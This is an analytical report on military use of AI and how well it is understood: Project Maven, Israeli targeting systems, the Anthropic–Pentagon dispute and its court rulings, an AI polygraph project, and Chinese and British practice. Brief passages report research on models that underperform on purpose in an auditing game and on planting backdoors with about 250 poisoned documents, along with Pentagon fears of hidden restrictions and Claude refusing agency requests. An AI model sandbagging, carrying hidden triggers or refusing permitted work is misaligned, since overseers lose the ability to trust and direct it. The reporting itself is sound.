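
The Army afterwards taught crews to question the computer's classifications, and the Air Force kept the authority to approve shots. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes recurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script. For about 20 years the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and he thought officials sometimes counted "a warm body" at the console as enough. Directive 3000.09 leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and officials could interpret that phrase just as loosely.

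Military Times reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for software that would combine radar, video and intelligence reports into missile warnings within five seconds and give each warning a confidence score. The software is supposed to support both human decisions and fully automated ones. A score of 95% would help a crew only if about 95% of warnings with that score proved correct in the airspace the crew was defending.

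### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The original software marked vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, describes Project Maven as the department's most visible AI tool and reports that officials were dividing it between offices. The Maven Smart System of 2026 combines many kinds of intelligence on one map and helps staff move from a detection to a strike.

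Google was an early contractor on Project Maven. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract when it expired in 2019. Palantir and other firms continued the work.

Maven's users include combat headquarters, intelligence analysts and logistics staff. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said there were more than 20,000 of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This claim covers speed and staffing but not accuracy, so the smaller team could also be making more mistakes.

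Published accuracy figures are rare. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Developers have presumably improved the software since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released newer figures. The old figures are useful mainly because they list snow separately, since an officer who knew only the 60% figure would trust Maven far too much in snow.

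### GenAI.mil

Google returned to military AI in December 2025 as the first supplier of a model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. By February 2026 the Pentagon claimed more than a million users, out of about three million people with access. A count of users includes people who tried it once, and it doesn't show whether they were rewriting an email or summarising intelligence.

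The launch announcement told staff that the system checked its answers against Google Search, which made them reliable and "dramatically" reduced the risk of hallucinations. The announcement gave no error rate. An assurance without a number can still sway users, as the experiment with West Point cadets showed. It would be more useful to tell them, for example, how many false statements testers found in 100 summaries of military documents.

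### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using AI to propose targets. In November 2023 their website described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that helps produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine in the targeting directorate generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 per year previously. His statement is evidence that AI greatly increased the number of proposed targets, but he gave no error rate.

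The most serious allegations rest on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which they said rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. Several independent accounts are better evidence than one, but readers can't check what each officer was in a position to see.

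The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the people who testified agree that a computer system combined information about people and that analysts used the results. They disagree about whether the system scored people and whether the human review was meaningful.

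According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the checkers presumably compared the results with other intelligence files, which can also be wrong. The public record does not show how many of the marked people the army attacked, or what role Lavender played in any particular death.

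### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The best evidence about AI in the Iran war comes from the lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Pentagon. In a signed memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. The memo, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is good evidence that Claude was part of systems used in fighting, though the quoted passage does not name the operation.

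The operation may not have been in Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after talks with the company collapsed. This is plausible because President Trump had given the Pentagon six months to stop using them, but "support" could mean anything from translating documents to ranking targets.

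Asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities". He was describing November, so his answer doesn't contradict the reports about the spring. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many targets AI systems proposed in Iran, how many of those were rejected by officers, or how many were wrong.

### The polygraph project

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people for security clearances, partly with polygraphs, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. A human examiner interprets the results. Defense News reported that the Pentagon's 2027 budget documents list a $31 million project to modernise the polygraph with "scoring algorithms", "decision aids" and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow.

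Slides that Defense News obtained through an open records request describe more ambitious research, under way since 2019. The Air Force had trained an early model of "deceptive speech" on text from Twitter, Reddit and other sources. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while language models analyse the audio, video and transcript. A human investigator watches and types in questions. The stated goal is to interpret an applicant's feelings with 75% accuracy.

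Reading emotions correctly would not be enough to detect lies, because an honest applicant can be afraid of losing a job. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told Defense News that neither people nor machines have reliable cues for detecting lies. In current research, AI analysis of speech, voices or faces is right about half the time. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people in clearance disputes, objected that AI would give the examiner an opinion instead of just readings, which raises the problem of automation bias.

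Even a lie detector with a 75% success rate would flag mostly honest people if few applicants lie. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are lying about something serious. A detector that correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest people would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest applicants, so only about 3% of those flagged would be lying. Accuracy might also be lower in practice. A Pentagon official said the models' training data came mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers, who don't risk their careers when they lie.

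After Defense News asked about these objections, DCSA said in autumn 2026 that active research for "Modernizing Polygraph" did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices, facial expressions or micro-expressions. The statement did not address other kinds of AI that look for deceptive language, and it did not rule out the scoring algorithms in the budget. Officials had previously called the work "Polygraph+" and "Credibility Assessment Modernization", so it is unclear whether "Modernizing Polygraph" covers all of the $31 million project. DCSA declined to explain its scope. According to the statement, the Air Force, which had built the early speech model, is no longer involved in the active research.

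### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

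Anthropic argued that it knew from training and testing Claude how the model fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also objected to using Claude for surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

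The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception, which would be hard in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case, citing the operational uncertainty when a company reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on. The argument is that the decision belongs to the government, whether or not Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

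On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that most of these actions were illegal, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to the evidence before Lin, a deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the government's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology,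 according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and that Michael emailed Amodei "we are very close here" two days after writing his memo.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind this designation, which covers manipulation by "any person", requires no bad motive. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. He was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic could build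 in during training, which its lack of access afterwards would not prevent. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

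The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader ban, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

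Other parts of the government still want the company's products. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds flaws in software. Participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been fixed. Using a model to check software but not to fight can be consistent, since a refusal would be much less dangerous during a software check.

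### Who may judge a model's reliability

Judge Lin considered whether the government had acted lawfully, and the appeals court considered whether the government's fears were reasonable. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The underlying disagreement was partly factual, and tests could have clarified, for example, how often Claude would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

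Anthropic knows how it trained the model and has seen the model fail in tests, but it cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. The Pentagon knows its missions, and it and its cloud suppliers test each new model before deployment by giving it realistic prompts and comparing the results with earlier models and human answers. A warning from the model's developer is therefore good evidence about the model's general weaknesses but weaker evidence about a particular mission. Neither side publishes its military test results, so outsiders cannot check either side's claims.

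The Pentagon's fear of hidden restrictions has a technical basis, since ordinary tests can miss behaviour planted in a model. Replacing Anthropic would not remove the problem, because the same is true of every other supplier's models. Inspecting the weights might reduce it, but neither side based its case on such an inspection.

Replacing Anthropic may not free the Pentagon from suppliers' limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei called an earlier version of OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", but he runs Anthropic, a competitor. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon accepted the same limits it had refused from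 Anthropic, or whether OpenAI's wording gives the Pentagon more freedom.

A supplier's technical judgement is separate from its right to forbid a use. The Pentagon could accept that Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures and still insist on making the final decision, as a commander may overrule an engineer. That would be easier to defend if the Pentagon had to record Anthropic's warning, the tests it ran in response and the name of the official who approved the use.

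### Missing comparisons, errors and performance data

The Patriot inquiries were unusually thorough because the victims were on the same side as the crews who killed them. Investigators had wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified. When a system wrongly identifies a house in enemy territory as a target, the strike may destroy the evidence, and the force responsible may never send anyone to inspect the site.

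Disclosing errors can make a better system look worse. Suppose one army's system makes 50 serious mistakes and outsiders learn of five, while another army's system makes ten and the army discloses them all. Anyone who counts published errors will conclude that the second system is twice as dangerous. In vetting, many errors may never come to light, because honest applicants who fail a polygraph usually can't prove they told the truth, and liars who pass have good reason to keep quiet.

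Field reports also lack a comparison case. They cannot show what would have happened in the 2003 war with Patriot in semi-automatic mode, which might have saved the F-18 but let a missile through. The published record does not show whether human analysts working without AI would have chosen better targets in Gaza or just fewer of them. An army could learn more by having a second team assess a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's recommendations, then comparing the team's and the machine's answers with what investigators later established. It could publish the error rates without revealing any targets.

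## Evidence from China, Britain and other states

In the United States, companies build the most capable models, defence agencies buy them, and very little of the publicly visible spending goes to understanding them. The evidence from other countries is thinner. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise for suppliers and let officers publish their worries about AI, but outsiders see almost no test results. Britain publishes its rules and a good deal of civilian research, but says little about the systems its forces and intelligence agencies use.

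### China's doctrine of intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives an army modern machinery, and informatisation connects it through networks and data. "Intelligentisation", the current aim, means using AI to interpret the data, speed up decisions and guide weapons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the official definitions are deliberately vague and that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war.

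PLA doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, command posts and communication links, and the PLA wants AI to help find them. If one relay aircraft connects ten ships, shooting it down may be worth more than sinking a ship. Chinese officials also regard AI as a rare chance to overtake the United States.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that he also called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. The speech is good evidence of what Xi wants, but not of how the PLA conducts tests.

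### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records are closer to practice than speeches, but the totals depend on what researchers count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, flagged 1,617 tenders in more than 850,000 records since 2020, using the Chinese keywords for "smart" and "intelligence". In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) identified more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 alone, counting anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, such as data management and virtual reality. Most of the difference between 1,617 and 9,000 probably comes from the definitions, so it would be a mistake to read it as growth.

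*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the best source on spending. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly a third of what the Pentagon wants to spend in one year on wider access to Maven. The notices exclude classified purchases, so we can't conclude from this comparison that China spends less on military AI than the United States.

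The PLA published 1,039 of the notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study's figure of 16% appears to be a mistake). Their total value rose by 12.5%.

Private companies matter in China too, though the state's own suppliers are stronger than in the United States. Eleven of the 15 leading suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. But McFaul and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Those companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state enterprises or the research institutions. Some of these companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

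The requests for proposals describe what the PLA hopes to get. In one, it seeks a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it seeks software that predicts social unrest and political tension from news and social media. Most budgets are small, and deadlines are often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is trying out prototypes and expects many to fail.

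Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the projects produced a working system. They used a language model to translate the documents, then checked the Chinese text of those they analysed. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents. Their main findings don't mention research into why models decide as they do. However, they grouped the requests by military task, so they could easily have missed a requirement for explanations in a request for a targeting tool.

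Newer documents specify particular commercial models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Its evidence that the PLA uses them for intelligence is weaker because it relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied an intelligence tool that uses them.

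DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so PLA researchers can study the models' internals without the company's help. American agencies cannot do this with a private model they rent. Foreign researchers can run the same experiments on the published versions, but not on any version the PLA has retrained.

Openly available Chinese models also create a problem for the United States. In late 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, after an investigation found that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were using them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen warned future models might have functions that ordinary security evaluations miss. TrojAI worked on this problem, and published weights at least let an inspector try its methods.

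### Chinese experts on opacity

Strategic plans are poor evidence of what engineers and officers think, and sceptics dismiss them as "cheap talk". CSET therefore studied articles in Chinese-language journals, beginning with 58 published from 2016 to 2020. Specialists write these articles mainly for one another, so they have less reason to impress foreigners.

Bresnick read 130 such articles from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 closely. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 listed no affiliation.

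Their concerns resemble the Pentagon's. They describe explainability as one of the main bottlenecks in AI, blame the "black-box problem" for making systems hard to predict, and worry that people will not trust recommendations they can't understand. They also warn of automation bias. One paper warns that poorly explained algorithms would be especially dangerous in nuclear command and early warning.

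Other complaints are more specific to China, which has not fought a war in over four decades and so has little combat data for training. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and some naval records exist only on paper. Some authors recommend training on simulated data. But if the simulator always puts tanks on sand, a classifier will learn to rely on the sand, and tests in the same simulator will not expose the mistake.

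The 59 articles can't show how common these worries are. Bresnick chose them because they discussed obstacles to military AI, so a large share was bound to express concern. Censorship could bias the sample the other way, since criticising the PLA can damage a career. Many of the writers also have no access to secret projects, and those who do would be unlikely to describe them. The sample is good evidence that Chinese specialists understand the problem of opacity and can discuss it in public, but not that their concerns influence what the PLA buys.

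According to The Week (2025), the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argues that machines should analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions, partly as protection against errors from opaque AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found that the number explicitly giving the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

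Much of that increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share with this message rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim also counted keywords, which shows how often a phrase appears but not how seriously anyone takes it. Still, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, controls the newspaper, so it has at least repeatedly approved the message.

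Lim sees a conflict between this message and the PLA's interest in decision-support software. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA views such software partly as a way to compensate for weak officers. Xi has removed most of his senior commanders, and by August 2026 only two of the commission's seven members remained. The conflict may be weaker than Lim suggests, because a weak officer can hold formal authority over the software, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did over their machine, and still approve whatever it recommends.

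He makes a stronger point about data. Officers who fear a purge may exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that uses their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Suppose each brigade has 100 vehicles and reports that 90% of them work, when only 60% do. If a mission requires 500 working vehicles, a planning system will assign six brigades, which should supply 540 but will supply only 360. Studying the model's weights would not reveal the fault, because the calculation is correct. Software that uses radar or camera images is much less exposed to this problem.

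*PLA Daily* published 77 articles that discussed faulty training data in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026, but Lim found none that connected it with false reporting by frightened officers. He points out that the newspaper could hardly publish such an argument, so the absence of such articles doesn't show that officers have failed to notice the connection.

In 2026 Chinese writers turned to the faults of language models. *PLA Daily* warned in June that models may tell commanders what they want to hear, according to Monexus News (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report. Ten days later, engineers at the institute that designed the J-20 stealth fighter published a warning about hallucinations, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026). These second-hand accounts suggest that public concern has shifted to newer systems, but neither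 gives an error rate for a Chinese military model.

### Britain's defence rules and its civilian institute

Britain splits the work among several bodies. The Ministry of Defence sets policy and buys equipment. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) employs its own scientists, unlike DARPA, and also pays universities and companies for research. GCHQ intercepts foreign communications and protects British networks. The AI Security Institute is civilian and belongs to the science ministry. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and mainly tests advanced commercial models.

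Understanding is one of five principles in the ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and designers must provide the means for it. The policy accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, and in those cases it requires that the people accountable for a system be able to audit either the system or its outputs. Good records of a classifier's answers could therefore satisfy this principle, much as they can satisfy the Pentagon's "traceable" principle.

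JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive issued in November 2024, turns the principles into duties. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and manage its risks throughout a system's life. Like Directive 3000.09, it describes what officials should do, but it does not record how often systems met the standard.

GCHQ has published little about how well its own models perform. It and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned a 2024 study from the Alan Turing Institute on how to tell senior officials about uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence. The study recommended formally accrediting the AI systems that analysts use and presenting technical detail in layers, so that a minister could read a short statement of a system's limits while a specialist examined the rest. The layered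 format would help an analyst who had a correct prediction but no source for it, provided that someone had measured the system's limits.

The most informative British research on model internals comes from the AI Security Institute. In a further experiment on the deliberately underperforming models from its auditing game, training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

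This might be enough for an agency that only wants to know what a model can do, since it can recover the ability without understanding why the model hid it, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether to trust the model. The institute also works with companies. Its study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

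### A French result

French public money has supported some of the more careful tests of explanations, though in civilian research. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues, some of them at a state-backed AI institute in Toulouse, showed people heat maps and then asked them to predict a classifier's answers. The experiments had 1,150 participants in total.

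One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the snow in the background, much as the tank classifier relied on sand. Heat maps helped people predict its answers, but they did not help when a classifier made mistakes on a much broader collection of photographs. Military users would encounter both errors caused by the background, which a heat map can reveal, and errors made when the model relied on the right object, which the map may not help explain.

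### Money, openness and companies

Neither China nor Britain publishes a figure for research on understanding military models. The public British sums are small. A laboratory for AI security research, whose partners include GCHQ, Dstl and the AI Security Institute, started in 2024 with £8.22 million. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control, began in 2025 with £15 million, about half the $40 million for AI Forge. That is large relative to Britain's defence budget, which is less than a tenth of the American one, but most of the British money is for subjects other than interpretability.

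The British government said in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. As in the United States, the large sums are for using AI rather than understanding its decisions.

Britain's leading public work on model internals comes from a civilian institute, whereas DARPA and IARPA fund much of the American government's effort. The British case is evidence against the idea that defence agencies naturally lead on understanding machine decisions. The Chinese case is inconclusive because the PLA might be funding excellent work in secret or none at all.

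### Whether competition rewards haste

People who fear an AI arms race argue that a state will field systems it doesn't understand because it expects its rival to do so. Part of this argument has good support. Most of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead, while American officials worried that China was, so each side can treat its own haste as catching up. The Chinese authors also feared arms races and pre-emptive strikes but still appeared to favour building the weapons.

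Several Chinese authors argue that an unreliable weapon is a military disadvantage, and that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all. An army that wants to win therefore has a selfish reason to test its systems.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a system works if the army fields it now, and *p*′ the higher chance after another year of study. A working system gains *G*, a failure costs *C*, and giving the rival a year's lead costs *L*. Fielding it now is better only if

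*L* > (*p*′ − *p*)(*G* + *C*)

If a year of study raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%, and *G* is 10 and *C* is 20, then the right-hand side is 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6. If *L* is 4, the army should wait, which is consistent with the reply.

But the army may not bear all the harm from a failure. If three-quarters of it falls on civilians or other countries, and the army ignores that part, *C* drops to 5 and the right-hand side to 3, so the army fields the system early. The reply is therefore more convincing about weapons that miss than about systems that escalate a crisis, because friendly fire harms the army itself, while everybody shares the risk of an accidental war.

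The army could also be wrong about *p*. If it believes the system already works 85% of the time, a year of study seems to add only five points, the right-hand side falls to 1.5, and the army fields the system even though it counts every loss. Opaque models make this mistake more likely because they can pass tests for reasons that will not hold in war. An army without recent combat has fewer chances to discover the mistake. Even the United States, which had plenty of combat experience by 2003, learned about Patriot's false alarms that year by shooting down friendly aircraft.

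Evidence that states have cut corners is weaker. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months look hasty, but building a prototype quickly may be a sensible way to find faults before buying in quantity. Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is more direct evidence, since he openly accepts the trade-off. But purchasing requests and speeches cannot show that an army skipped a particular test because of its rival.

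Bresnick suggests that China and the United States discuss standards for testing military AI and limits on its role in nuclear command. An agreement that made both countries wait would reduce *L* in the formula, perhaps to almost nothing, and remove the reason to hurry. Each side would need a way to check that the other was waiting, which is difficult because a software update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks.
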